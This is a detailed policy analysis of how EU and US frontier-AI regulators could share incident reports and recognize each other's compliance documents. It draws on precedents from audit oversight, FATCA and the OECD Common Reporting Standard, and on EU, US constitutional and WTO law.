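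In February 2026, SEC chairman Paul Atkins told senators that the PCAOB's new members would look into suspicions that China was gaming the agreement (Roland, 2026, *US SEC's Atkins says PCAOB members to review China compliance*). He wanted to know whether competent auditors following American rules had robust access to the Chinese companies.

The PCAOB's chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, spent four days in mainland China in October, where he watched an inspection in Shanghai and met the head of the securities regulator and a deputy finance minister. Caixin's *PCAOB在上海进行审计检查 主席现场观摩* (2026) reports that it was the first visit to the mainland by a PCAOB leader. China Economic Review's *US top auditor visits China for inspections* (2026) describes it as part of an effort to sustain the agreement. The visit shows that cooperation continues, but not whether inspectors see everything they ask for.

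For AI, the United States could be the government that withholds information. CAISI tests whether models could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and US officials may consider some of the results too sensitive to share with the AI Office. Even an agreement like IOSCO's would let them refuse on grounds of essential national interest. The Commission could respond as Congress did, by denying developers the benefit of recognition until US officials shared more, but this would penalize developers for a decision they did not control.

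### What AI authorities are allowed to share

Article 78 of the AI Act contains the EU's main rule on sharing confidential information with foreign regulators. It requires the Commission to protect trade secrets and other confidential information that it obtains under the Act. The Commission may exchange such information with regulators outside the EU where necessary, if the two have a confidentiality arrangement that guarantees adequate protection and the exchange complies with the relevant international and trade agreements.

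The article does not require the Commission to find the other country's law equivalent first. The AI Office and a foreign regulator could therefore start exchanging information years before anyone decided on recognition, the order financial regulators prefer.

It is less certain which American bodies qualify. California's attorney general enforces a statute on frontier AI and so looks like a regulatory authority, though the article does not mention the states of a federal country. CAISI is a harder case because it tests models but has no power to regulate their developers. The Commission might instead have to share confidential material with a federal agency that does regulate, or rely on the developer's consent.

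California's rules create problems for both sending and receiving information. SB 53's list of officials who may receive incident reports leaves out foreign regulators, and its exemption from public records requests covers only documents that the state receives under SB 53. If the AI Office sent California a full model report, the state would need another legal ground for keeping it from the public. A developer would want that ground established before the report was shared.

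Developers give CAISI access under voluntary agreements, and they might offer less access or end the agreements if CAISI passed its findings to the AI Office, which can fine them. The AI Office could promise not to use the findings for enforcement, but then it could not easily act on any danger they revealed. IOSCO members avoid this problem because they share information expressly for enforcement and can usually compel firms to provide it.

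### Cooperation between AI institutes

Government institutes that test AI models have cooperated more readily, perhaps because most have no power to impose penalties. In 2024 the US AI Safety Institute (now CAISI) and its British counterpart jointly tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release. A joint test lets each institute watch how the other works, which is the closest AI equivalent to observing a factory inspection.

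An international network of such institutes began work in November 2024, with the United States and the EU among its founding members. Its members compare testing methods and run joint exercises, which could eventually help the AI Office judge whether a CAISI evaluation was good enough to accept. But membership does not oblige them to share a developer's confidential documents or warn each other about a particular incident.

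In April 2024 the EU and the US also agreed on a dialogue between the AI Office and the US institute to exchange scientific information on benchmarks, risks and technological trends. Such a dialogue can build trust among specialists. To support recognition, an arrangement with CAISI or a state would also have to cover named companies, specify how each side could use what it learned, and commit both sides to reporting serious problems.

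A more recent agreement, between the United Kingdom and Canada, comes closer to this but still falls well short. On 13 October 2026 the two allies renewed an AI security partnership they had begun in May 2024. According to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026), their institutes will hold regular exchanges on frontier models' capabilities, emerging risks and evaluation methods. The governments have agreed only to explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations.

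They also plan to develop interoperable standards "to enable recognition and broad uptake of appropriate AI security practices". If both countries' evaluators followed such a standard, each government could more easily accept the other's tests. But the phrase refers to the practices of developers and other organizations, and does not commit either government to accept compliance with the other's law.

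The partnership will send some sensitive reports through Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States. These governments already share secrets, so they need fewer new safeguards to exchange details of a dangerous capability. The EU is not a member, so the AI Office could learn of a test result only after officials in London, Ottawa and Washington had discussed it.

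The AI Office and California could begin with a short memorandum that names a contact on each side, allows questions about particular developers, limits how each authority uses the answers, and requires a warning if a leak or court order threatens to expose them. California's legislature would probably have to add foreign regulators to SB 53's list of recipients before the state could share an incident report. The two authorities could also examine one model report together and compare the questions each would ask the developer. The Commission would learn more about California's ability to supervise from this exercise than from another comparison of the two laws.

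## Reporting once and exchanging automatically: the tax model

Securities regulators mostly share information on request. Tax authorities also exchange data on millions of bank accounts automatically every year. Typically, a bank files a report with its own country's tax office, which forwards it to the country where the customer owes tax. The two countries can have different tax laws because the receiving country applies its own law to the data.

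A similar system for frontier AI would let a developer report an incident once, and the report would go to every authority concerned. Nobody would have to decide whether California's law was as good as the EU's.

### The 30 percent threat

The United States taxes its citizens wherever they live, but the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) used to know little about a foreign account unless the owner declared it. In 2010 Congress passed the Foreign Account Tax Compliance Act (FATCA), which requires foreign banks, funds and certain insurers to identify American customers and report their accounts.

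Congress had little direct power over a bank in Belgium or Switzerland, so it targeted the bank's American income. An institution that doesn't register and agree to report faces a 30 percent tax on certain payments from US sources, according to the IRS. Such a bank would lose $3 million on $10 million of interest from American bonds.

According to International Tax Review's *US opens FATCA implementation to the world*, some jurisdictions protested that their privacy laws barred banks from reporting directly to the US authorities. Under Swiss bank secrecy law, an employee who reported could even be prosecuted. Banks in such countries had to choose between breaking local law by reporting and paying the American tax for not reporting.

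In February 2012 the United States and five European governments announced that they would look for a way around this, and the US Treasury went on to publish two model agreements:

- Under Model 1, the bank reports to its own tax authority, which sends the data to the IRS. The bank is then obeying its own country's law.
- Under Model 2, the bank's government lets it report directly to the IRS. If a customer refuses consent, the bank reports only totals, and the IRS can ask the government for the details.

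The US Treasury's *Foreign Account Tax Compliance Act* lists 113 jurisdictions with agreements, including some, such as China, that have agreed on the terms but not signed. Only 14 use Model 2, and one of these, Switzerland, has signed a Model 1 agreement to replace its Model 2 agreement.

### One account, from Antwerp to the IRS

Suppose a woman in Antwerp was born in Boston and has $90,000 in a Belgian bank. Her account would reach the IRS in five steps:

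1. The bank finds an American birthplace in its records and asks her to complete a US tax form.
2. After the end of the year, it prepares a report with her name, address, date of birth, taxpayer number, account number, balance and interest.
3. It files the report with Belgium's finance ministry, as a Belgian law of 2015 requires.
4. The ministry encrypts the report and sends it through the IRS's *International Data Exchange Service*, which uses one standard machine-readable format.
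5. The IRS uses the taxpayer number to compare the report with her tax return.

Belgium doesn't have to agree that an American citizen with a Belgian bank account should pay American tax. But it did have to make its banks look for American citizens, a category that Belgian tax law doesn't use. Belgium's reporting rules have to produce the information the IRS needs, even if the two countries' tax rules differ.

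Enforcement also starts in the partner country. Under the standard Model 1 text, the IRS tells the partner authority about serious failures, and that authority applies its own penalties. If the failures continue for 18 months, the United States can treat the bank as a non-participant, which brings back the 30 percent tax.

### The Common Reporting Standard

FATCA served one country. In 2014 the OECD, working with the G20, turned the idea into the Common Reporting Standard (CRS), which any country could join. Financial institutions identify customers who are tax residents of another participating country, and the tax authorities exchange the data every year.

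The OECD's *Ensuring the effective implementation of the AEOI Standard* (2025) describes what each country has to set up: a domestic law that makes banks collect the data, an international legal basis for sending it, and a computer system that connects to a shared transmission network. Most countries rely on a multilateral tax convention and a competent-authority agreement, in which their tax offices settle what they will send, when and how. This avoids much negotiation, because 116 jurisdictions would need 6,670 separate agreements to cover every pair.

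A country must also show that it can keep data safe before receiving any, according to the OECD's *Terms of Reference for the Confidentiality and Data Safeguards Assessment*. Information security experts from other member countries check its systems before and after exchanges begin. The results are confidential, but the effects of a problem can be public. Curaçao, for example, sent data to 78 partners in 2024 and then suspended its exchanges while it reviewed its safeguards.

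The latest global figures are for 2024, when authorities exchanged information on 171 million accounts holding almost €13 trillion, according to the OECD's *International community meets in New Delhi to reflect on latest advances* (2025). Greece's tax chief was still using these figures in October 2026, Dnews' *Πιτσιλής* (2026) reports. RegFollower gives a partial figure for 2025, saying that Asian authorities received data on 76 million accounts.

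Jurisdictions have found it easier to pass good laws than to apply them well. The OECD found that 97 percent of the 118 jurisdictions it assessed had legal frameworks fully or substantially in line with the standard. Reviewers also assessed how well 108 of them applied it, and found that 68 were on track and 21 had fundamental deficiencies.

Large multinationals have a separate system that is closer to what AI developers would need. The parent company normally files one report with its home tax authority, covering its profits, taxes and activities in each country, and that authority shares the report with the others. OECD's *Country-by-Country Reporting* (2026) assessed 142 jurisdictions, partly on whether they use the reports appropriately. Tax authorities may use the reports to choose which companies to examine, but not as a substitute for an examination. If the home authority fails to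 share the report, another country can generally require the local subsidiary to file it.

### Did the exchanges work?

Before these reforms, owners failed to report more than 90 percent of offshore financial wealth to tax authorities, according to the EU Tax Observatory's *From Tax Secrecy to Tax Transparency* (2026). Studies of bank deposits suggest that the exchanges changed behavior. In a 2019 OECD working paper, Pierce O'Reilly, Kevin Parra Ramirez and Michael Stemmer linked automatic exchange to a fall of about 22 percent in foreigners' deposits in international financial centers. In a 2020 study, Elisa Casi, Christoph Spengel and Barbara Stage estimated a smaller fall of a little over 10 percent and found signs that some money had moved to the United States, which had not joined the CRS.

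The direction of the effect is fairly convincing, but a fall in deposits doesn't prove that the owners paid their tax. Some could have bought property or moved the money somewhere that didn't report it. The OECD says governments have identified at least €135 billion in extra tax, interest and penalties, but this includes amounts from voluntary disclosure programs and offshore investigations.

Independent researchers have had trouble checking the system because governments restrict access to the data. In *Assessing the coverage of the automatic exchange of information under the CRS*, Boas, Collin and colleagues (2025) obtained totals from 16 countries, covering roughly 30 percent of the global amount for 2022. They found that the data had become substantially larger and better in recent years.

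American auditors were more critical of FATCA. In 2018 the Treasury's inspector general for tax administration reported that the IRS had spent nearly $380 million on it and was still not ready to enforce it. In 2019 the Government Accountability Office found that missing and incorrect taxpayer numbers made it hard to match foreign reports with tax returns. Although the United States had persuaded much of the world to report to it, the office also found that many Americans abroad still had to report the same accounts on two forms, one for the IRS and one for the Treasury's financial crimes unit.

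### What Washington sends back

Under the reciprocal version of the Model 1 FATCA agreement, the United States sends data in return, but less than it receives. It sends details of interest and certain other income but no account balances. These agreements also commit the US government to support laws that would make the exchange equal, according to the OECD, but the exchange is still unequal more than a decade later.

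If the AI Office and California exchanged whatever each already collects, the exchange would also be unequal, because the EU requires more detailed incident reports than California does. Europe might still gain, because most frontier developers are American and even a short report on one of their models could be useful.

### Accidental Americans

The woman in Antwerp may have left Boston as a baby. People like her, who are US citizens by birth but have no other tie to the country, call themselves accidental Americans. Some have challenged FATCA under EU data protection law.

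One of them and an association complained to Belgium's data protection authority in 2020. The authority prohibited the transfers in 2023, but a court annulled the decision because it was poorly reasoned. In April 2025 the authority gave the finance ministry a year to make the transfers comply with the GDPR. The ministry appealed again, and the court has now put 13 questions to the EU's Court of Justice, according to the Belgian Data Protection Authority's *FATCA* (2025).

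One serious objection is that Belgium sends the data every year, even without reason to suspect the customer of evading tax. Others are that the agreement has no time limit for keeping the data and that its stated purposes may be too vague, according to PPC Land's *CJEU takes on FATCA* (2026). The Belgian government relies partly on a GDPR rule that preserves older international agreements if they complied with the EU law of the time. It also points to France, where the highest administrative court upheld a similar agreement in 2019. The Belgian court found the French reasoning too brief to settle the matter and noted that EU case law had since become stricter.

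The Court of Justice does not appear to have ruled by late October 2026, when Pinner (2026), in *EU Privacy Board Urged To Confirm Limits On Tax Data Swaps*, reported on the campaigners' latest appeal to regulators. If the EU's agreements no longer applied, banks could again be directly subject to the US rules, according to Mondaq's *EU Court Of Justice To Examine GDPR Compliance*. That would revive the conflict the agreements had resolved.

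AI incident reports would contain far less personal data, but an agreement to exchange them should still state its purpose and set a date for deleting the data.

### A shared form for AI incidents

The OECD has already drafted a form with 29 items of information, selected from 88 in four existing databases and classification schemes (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025, *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*). The expert group behind it had four chairs, including a European Commission official and two US government officials, so officials on both sides already know the form.

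Only seven items are mandatory: a title, a description, the AI system's role, the reporter's identity, supporting material, the severity and the type of harm. The date, the country, the model's name and the developer's name are all optional. That makes sense for a form that anyone can submit, since a victim may not know which model was involved. It is too little for a regulator. The framework lets authorities make more items mandatory, and for frontier developers they should at least require:

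- the model version, and whether it was on the market or still in testing
- the date, and the countries affected
- what the developer has done since

The framework is meant to complement national forms, so for now it would give developers an extra form to fill in. Christoph notes that the Commission has also published its own template for incidents involving general-purpose models. The two authorities would have to agree that one form was enough.

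The G7's Hiroshima AI Process produced a separate reporting framework for organizations that develop advanced AI. According to OECD's *Common Reporting Framework of AI Incidents*, it is meant to make their measures against risk more transparent and easier to compare. It could provide common headings for safety frameworks, but it is voluntary and doesn't replace incident reports.

### Where the report would go

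California's emergency office is the obvious home recipient for most American developers, and the AI Office for European ones. The table shows how much of the tax system already has an equivalent.

| Part of the system | Bank accounts | Frontier AI incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Common form | One machine-readable format | The OECD form, with most items optional |
| Permission to share | Tax conventions and competent-authority agreements | The AI Act allows it under conditions; California's law does not list foreign regulators as recipients |
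| Shared channel | A common transmission system | None publicly known |
| Check on recipients | Security review before any data arrive | None publicly known |
| Timing | Once a year | Within days |

Timing is a good reason not to copy Model 1. It matters little if the IRS receives a bank balance nine months after the year ends. But if a developer took the full 15 days California allows to report a serious cybersecurity breach and the state then forwarded the report, Brussels would receive it at least ten days after the Code of Practice's deadline. The form should therefore go to every recipient at once, and the home authority could take the lead on follow-up questions.

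Banks also needed Model 1 because local law stopped them from reporting to a foreign government. AI developers don't generally have this problem, since OpenAI and Anthropic already report to the Commission. Sending their reports through Sacramento would add delay without removing a legal obstacle. A shared system would help by sparing developers the second form and letting authorities see reports that their own laws don't entitle them to.

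A system that only forwarded reports required by the home authority would also miss some incidents completely, probably including the Hugging Face breach. California could require developers to report whatever the EU considers an incident, much as Belgium made its banks look for American citizens. A simpler rule would have developers file the shared form whenever any participating authority's law required it, and state which law that was. California would then receive the report without adopting the EU's definition of an incident.

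Wider circulation would be risky because a report could describe a weakness that other attackers might use, and each additional recipient makes a leak more likely. All participants could receive a short factual notice, while the technical details went only to authorities that had passed a security review like the one for tax data.

Developers might also write less candidly if more authorities could use a report against them. Wei and Heim (2025) list the policy goal first among the seven design choices in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*. If the main goal is to learn from incidents, authorities that receive a report only because of the agreement could promise to use it for warnings and research but not for penalties. An authority whose own law required the report could still enforce that law.

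### Why a bank balance travels better than a safety argument

A balance of $90,000 means the same thing in Brussels and Washington. The IRS can compare it with a tax return without knowing how Belgian officials think about risk. Yet many of these simple reports were hard to use because they lacked taxpayer numbers.

A safety framework might state that a model's safeguards reduce the risk of biological misuse to an acceptable level. To use that statement, an official has to know how the developer tested the safeguards, how hard the testers tried to defeat them, and what the developer considers acceptable. The official has no equivalent of a tax return to compare the statement with. Even if California forwarded the framework to the AI Office in a standard format, officials there would still have to judge the argument for themselves.

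Incident reports contain both kinds of information. Authorities can exchange the date, the model version and the number of people hurt almost as easily as a bank balance, but often not the cause, which may take weeks to establish and which the developer may dispute. Even the OECD form's severity scale, which runs from "hazard" to "disaster", could mislead, because two developers might rate the same event differently and the totals would then be less comparable than they look.

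Regulators could therefore start with a small set of facts and treat the rest as a reason to ask questions, as tax offices do with multinationals' reports. They should also avoid putting too much detail into the fixed format, because changing it later is slow. The OECD finished its latest update to the CRS in 2023 for exchanges starting in 2027, and 40 of 124 jurisdictions expected to need up to three more years.

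### What would replace the withholding threat

The EU can already fine developers or restrict their models, so it doesn't need an equivalent of FATCA's 30 percent tax to make them report. But it has no way to make an American authority take part. FATCA put pressure on foreign governments indirectly, because their banks wanted to avoid the tax and needed legal permission to report. If the EU penalized developers until California agreed to share information, it would risk a trade dispute with Washington, and California might still refuse.

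Relief from a second filing is a milder incentive. Developers would welcome it, but an incident form takes far less work than a model report, so they might not lobby hard for it.

Reciprocity is more promising. The AI Office could share its incident reports with authorities that share theirs. State emergency officials in California would have good reason to want them, because under the Code the AI Office should receive reports of some breaches that California's law doesn't cover. The AI Office should still send urgent warnings to authorities that don't reciprocate, since withholding a warning about a dangerous model to gain leverage could get people hurt.

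The CRS shows that a reporting system can spread without a withholding tax. By 2025, 127 jurisdictions had joined or promised to, under pressure from the G20 and regular reviews by other members. But the United States was able to stay out and still receive data under FATCA because foreign banks needed access to its markets. Most frontier developers are American, so US authorities may again see little need to offer as much information as they receive.

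## Who has the legal power to recognize: the EU AI Act and US law

An agency needs legal authority to accept even a shared incident form in place of its own, and without that authority the form saves developers no work. Wider recognition requires more authority. The European Commission currently has no power to declare an American AI law equivalent to EU law. California could accept European documents by changing its own statute, but it has limited freedom to make an agreement with the EU.

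### The missing power in the AI Act

The Commission recognized American stock exchanges in 2017 using a power that legislators had written into an EU financial law. The GDPR gives it a similar power over data transfers. The AI Act gives it no such power for general-purpose models, and under the EU treaties the Commission can't create one for itself.

Without new legislation, the Commission can change the 10^25 threshold for these models and update the annexes that list what technical documentation must contain. It can do so only to keep up with technological developments, which would not include a new American law.

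The Digital Omnibus, a 2026 package of amendments to the Act, does not appear to have filled the gap, but it did introduce a kind of equivalence inside EU law. The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) contains the compromise that negotiators reached on 6 May, which deals with high-risk AI systems in products such as toys and lifts that already have to meet EU product safety laws. If one of those laws gives people the same level of protection as a requirement in the AI Act, the Commission may limit that requirement. It must specify the products, the requirement and the conditions, and it may not reduce the level of protection.

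European legislators were therefore willing to let one law stand in for part of another, but both laws had to be European.

### What Article 39 covers

The Act does provide for agreements with other countries, but these concern who may assess certain high-risk AI systems. Some of these systems, including certain facial recognition systems, need a check by a notified body, an organization that a member state has authorized to assess products against EU rules. According to the European Commission's *Article 39*, which gives the text as of 27 July 2026, assessment bodies from a non-EU country may do this work if the EU has an agreement with that country. They must also meet the Act's requirements for notified bodies or ensure an equivalent level of compliance.

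If the EU made such an agreement with the United States, a laboratory in Boston could test a facial recognition system and certify that it met the AI Act. The EU would not have to accept compliance with American law as a substitute. The 1998 EU–US agreement recognizes product testing in the same narrow way.

Recital 127 of the AI Act urges the Commission to "actively explore" international instruments and pursue mutual recognition agreements, but a recital only explains a law and cannot give the Commission a power that the articles leave out. Recital 127 also covers only the results of conformity assessments. Providers of general-purpose models don't need a certificate from a notified body, so a model report would contain nothing that an agreement under Article 39 could recognize.

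### Using American documents under the existing Act

The Commission could still give American documents some weight without a new power. The table compares four ways of doing so.

| Route | Who decides | What an American filing could achieve | What the developer would still owe |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Alternative adequate means" (Articles 53 and 55) | The Commission, for one developer at a time | Serve as evidence that the developer meets a European duty | Every duty in the Act, including whatever the filing omits |
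| A revised Code of Practice (Article 56) | The AI Office organizes the drafting, and the Commission judges the result | Replace a separate European document if it has the same contents | Everything the Code requires, sent to the AI Office |
| A harmonized standard (Article 40) | European standards bodies write it, and the Commission publishes its reference | Benefit from a legal presumption of compliance if it follows the standard | Duties outside the standard, and answers to the AI Office's questions |
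| Enforcement discretion | The Commission | Persuade the Commission not to impose a fine | The full legal duty |

A developer that hasn't signed the Code must demonstrate alternative adequate means of compliance. Meta became subject to this requirement when it declined to sign in 2025. In guidelines from that year, the Commission suggests a gap analysis, in which the developer compares its own measures with those in the Code. A developer could submit its Californian framework with this analysis. It might point to the framework's section on cyberattacks, admit that the framework doesn't cover harmful manipulation, and attach a new chapter on it. The AI Office would then assess the full submission.

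The developer can choose another way to meet the European duty, but the duty stays the same. If the Commission accepted one developer's package, a second developer would have an example to follow but no right to the same result. Still, this route is available now and works much like the reconciliation the SEC used to require from foreign companies.

Article 56 requires the AI Office to take account of international approaches when it helps to draw up codes. This applies only to drafting, so a developer can't use it to insist that the office accept a foreign document. However, a revised Code could let signatories submit a framework written for another law if it contained everything the Code requires. The revised Code could not waive any part of Article 55, because the Commission has to check that a code covers the duties in the Act.

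Harmonized standards would give developers more certainty. European standards bodies can adopt an international standard as their own, and SB 53 already requires large developers to explain how they use international standards. One standard could therefore support filings in both the EU and California, as the IASB's standards do for company accounts across jurisdictions. But no harmonized standard for frontier models appears to be in force. According to the Council text, late standards made compliance with the rules for high-risk systems more burdensome than expected. A standard for frontier risks could take just as long and be partly outdated by the time it arrived.

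Enforcement discretion would be the quickest route. The Act allows the Commission to fine providers but does not require it to, so the Commission could announce that it would not pursue a developer with a complete Californian filing. The CFTC's temporary relief for foreign dealers in 2013 worked similarly. But the developer would still be breaking the AI Act, and a later Commission could reverse the policy. Companies that build products on the model could still lodge complaints, and the Act's panel of independent scientists could still alert the AI Office to a risk.

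A treaty could go further than any of these. International agreements bind the EU's institutions and prevail over ordinary EU legislation, so one with the United States could establish recognition without amending the AI Act. The Council, which represents the member states, would have to authorize the talks and conclude the agreement, normally with Parliament's consent.

The Commission can't take this step alone. In *France v Commission* (1994), the Court of Justice annulled the Commission's attempt to conclude an antitrust cooperation agreement with the United States. In 2016 the court held that the Commission had needed the Council's approval even to sign a non-binding memorandum with Switzerland. The Commission may have more freedom with a purely technical arrangement, especially since Article 78 already provides for confidentiality arrangements with foreign regulators. But a memorandum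 that committed the AI Office to accept Californian filings would probably exceed the Commission's power to act alone.

### What a state can accept on its own

California's legislature has the power to amend SB 53 so that a framework prepared under the EU's Code would meet the Californian duty if the developer also published it. The amendment would set a rule for companies in California's own market without promising the EU anything. New York similarly lets many people with foreign law degrees take its bar exam without needing an agreement with the country where they studied.

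Legislators would have to change SB 53 before a European document could satisfy it, because the law's existing recognition provision covers only federal rules on incident reporting. The attorney general could choose not to sue a developer that had written a good European document, but the developer would still be in breach.

Legislators would also have to decide which version of the Code to accept, because courts are sometimes wary of state laws that adopt another body's future rules automatically. They could avoid much of this problem by naming the Code of July 2025 and requiring the state to approve any later version before it counted.

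### When federal foreign policy gets in the way

Making an agreement with a foreign government is harder. The US Constitution bars states from entering treaties and requires Congress's consent for an agreement or compact with a foreign power. Since *Virginia v. Tennessee* (1893), the Supreme Court has interpreted the second rule, mostly in disputes about agreements between states, as requiring consent only if an agreement increases state power by encroaching on federal power, although the literal text would cover almost any written understanding. Many states have reciprocal driving license arrangements with countries such as Germany and South Korea.

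Federal policy can also override a state law when the state has made no agreement. In *Crosby v. National Foreign Trade Council* (2000), the Supreme Court struck down a Massachusetts law that restricted state purchases from companies doing business in Burma. Congress had passed its own sanctions and given the president freedom to tighten or lift them. The state law reduced that freedom, because a president who wanted to reward Burma for reforms could not lift Massachusetts's restrictions.

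*American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003) is closer to the AI question because it concerned disclosure. California required insurers to reveal details of policies that they or related companies had sold in Europe between 1920 and 1945, so that Holocaust survivors and victims' heirs could claim unpaid money. Meanwhile, the president made an agreement with Germany that favored settling such claims through a compensation fund and a voluntary process. The Court ruled 5–4 that California's law interfered with the president's foreign policy.

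Neither case seems to prevent California from accepting a European safety framework today, because there is no federal statute or known agreement with the EU on these disclosures that this would conflict with. The Carolina Principles oppose new AI rules, but accepting a European framework would make California's existing rules easier to satisfy.

The risk would increase if the president signed an AI agreement with the EU on different terms. A challenge would also have a ready plaintiff, because a December 2025 executive order told the attorney general to form a task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws, Broadband Breakfast reports. The privacy group EPIC argues that the president can't abolish state laws by executive order, but under *Garamendi* a formal agreement with a foreign government can override them without an act of Congress.

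### Pollution allowances from Quebec

California already accepts a foreign government's emission allowances in place of its own. The state's carbon market requires large polluters to hand in an allowance for each ton of greenhouse gas they emit. Since 2014, companies in California and Quebec have been able to use allowances issued by either government.

A 2012 state law required the governor to make several findings before California could link its carbon market to another, including that the other program was at least as strict as California's and that California could still enforce its own law. State legislators have already written an equivalence test for a foreign regulatory system, and they could adapt it for SB 53.

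The Trump administration sued over the link in October 2019, arguing that California had made an unlawful treaty or compact and had intruded on foreign policy. A federal judge in Sacramento rejected these claims in two rulings in 2020. In March he found that the agreement with Quebec was not a treaty and did not need Congress's consent. Each government had kept the right to change its own program or leave, and the agreement had not created a joint regulator with power over them. In July he found that the federal government had not shown that the link clearly conflicted with its foreign policy. The federal government appealed but dropped the case in 2021, after President Biden took office.

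The rulings are encouraging, but they came from a trial court and don't bind other judges. An AI agreement might also be harder to defend, because the federal government treats frontier models as a national security matter and has restricted foreigners' access to some of them. California could reduce the risk by putting its acceptance of European documents in a statute. It could then limit any memorandum with the AI Office to exchanging information, and keep the right to withdraw at any time.

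### What the FRONTIER Act would change

A federal law could remove many of these difficulties or make them irrelevant. As introduced, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would put a new under secretary of commerce in charge of frontier AI. It would require large developers to publish a safety framework and undergo an annual audit of whether they followed it. The largest developers would also have to hire a federally licensed verification organization to judge whether their safeguards were good enough.

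Section 9 would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting. The sponsors meant to include existing state laws, and the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names those of California, New York and Illinois as targets. But the word "new" leaves room to argue that older laws survive. If courts sided with the sponsors, California would have few duties left for a European filing to satisfy. States could still enforce general laws, protect minors and set rules for their own use of AI.

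The bill has no clause on recognizing foreign law. It mentions international practice only when it requires a framework to explain how the developer incorporates "widely-accepted national, international, and industry approaches". But it lets the under secretary set the formats for reports, which would allow a common incident form. It also doesn't require a verification organization to be American, so one evaluator could perhaps hold a federal license and do the outside evaluation that the EU's Code requires. Hadfield and Clark's proposal for private regulators relies on the same idea.

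The bill would also bring US duties closer to EU ones. Unlike SB 53, it would count a loss of control as a critical incident even if nobody was hurt. A breach like the one at Hugging Face would therefore be more likely to qualify, and the developer would have 72 hours to report it. Only federal staff with a specific need to know and state attorneys general who had opted in could see the reports. The bill makes no provision for foreign regulators, so the developer could not assume that the US government would tell the EU about the breach.

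Even if the American and EU reports looked alike, they would rest on different tests. A verification organization would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, while the test under the EU's Code is whether the risk itself is acceptable. Suppose a model could greatly speed up drug discovery but also gave a small group modest help with a biological weapon. An American verifier might approve it because of the benefits, while a European official could reject it on the same evidence. The Commission would miss this difference if it compared only the reports' headings.

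### The bill after the midterms

The FRONTIER Act has not become law. Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced it on 23 July 2026, and the House sent it to two committees the same day (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). In September, Obernolte hoped for a November hearing and thought a full House vote was possible in December (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). Crowell & Moring counted 11 co-sponsors from both parties in mid-November.

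The Democrats' victory has since changed the bargain. On 19 November Trahan published a summary of a revised bill that would override weaker state laws but let more protective ones stand. Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026) reports that the bill would also let federal officials order developers to correct inadequate safeguards. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, according to a Politico report cited by Lau and colleagues. Trahan had not released the full text by late November.

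The incoming leadership seems to favor her version. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that Ted Lieu, whom House Democrats elected to their fourth-highest post in November, would reject a bill that treats federal standards as a ceiling and is drafting his own disclosure bill.

If the current bill doesn't pass before the new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it. The new House will be friendlier to the bill, but Democrats will have 56 of the 100 seats in the Senate, four short of the number usually needed to end debate. They will also lack the two-thirds majorities needed to override a veto by President Trump.

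Under the original version, the European Commission could assess one national law and deal with one federal official. The revised version would still let it assess the federal law, but developers might also have duties in California or Illinois that no European decision could remove.

Broadband Breakfast also asks who would decide whether a state law is "more protective". That decision could be difficult if, for example, a state required reports within 24 hours but covered few kinds of incident, while federal law allowed 72 hours but covered many more. American officials or judges would then have to decide, as the CFTC does with foreign rules, whether to compare the two laws as a whole or one provision at a time.

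### Why other countries must get a chance

Trade law limits how selective the EU or the US can be. Article VII of the General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS), a World Trade Organization (WTO) treaty, lets a member recognize licenses, certificates or requirements that a service supplier has met in a particular country. If the member does this through an agreement, other interested members must have an adequate opportunity to join or negotiate a comparable one. If it does this unilaterally, other members must have a chance to show that it should recognize their requirements too.

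If the Commission accepted Californian safety frameworks and South Korea then asked for the same treatment, the Commission would not have to agree, but it would have to give Korea a fair opportunity to show that its law was good enough. It also could not use recognition to discriminate between countries or as a disguised trade barrier. The EU would have to notify the WTO of the measure and, if it planned an agreement, tell other WTO members about the talks early enough for them to express an interest.

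California would face the same limits if it accepted European filings, because GATS also covers measures by regional governments. The federal government would have to answer a complaint from another country, even though it had no part in California's decision.

Article VII may not apply. It concerns the authorization, licensing and certification of service suppliers, while the AI Act lets developers sell models without a license. If recognition fell outside the article, GATS's general rule against favoring one member's suppliers over another's would still apply, but the EU would lose the article's express permission to recognize some countries before others. A trade panel might also treat a downloadable model as a good and apply different rules. In any of these cases, the safest course is to publish criteria that every country can try to meet.

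A government that ignored these rules might not face consequences for years. The WTO's Appellate Body has been unable to hear appeals since December 2019, so a losing party can often block a final ruling by appealing. But the rules still matter when the EU drafts legislation, because its lawyers will check the text against them.

### Drafting the missing power

The EU could give the Commission the power to recognize foreign compliance by adding one article to the AI Act's chapter on general-purpose models. The article could let the Commission decide that a document required by the law of a third country, or of a territory within it, meets specified obligations under Article 53 or 55. The GDPR already lets the Commission make an adequacy decision for a territory within a country. If the new article didn't mention territories, a court might conclude that the Commission could recognize the United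 States but not California.

The table sets out what else the article would need to settle.

| Element | Possible rule |
|---|---|
| Procedure | The Commission adopts an implementing act after consulting the AI Board and obtaining a vote by member states' representatives |
| Test | The foreign document, with any required supplement, lets the AI Office judge the model's risks as well as a European document would |
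| Scope | Each decision lists the accepted foreign provisions and the European duties they satisfy |
| Who benefits | Any provider legally bound by the listed provisions, wherever it is based |
| Delivery | The provider sends the full document to the AI Office, including passages withheld from the public |
| Powers kept | The AI Office can still request information, examine models and impose fines |
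| Openness | Any country can ask for an assessment under published criteria |
| Ending | The Commission can suspend a decision at once if the foreign law lapses or enforcement stops; otherwise it gives notice and a reason related to AI safety |
| Past filings | If a court annuls a decision, the Commission can require missing documents but can't fine a provider for having relied on it |

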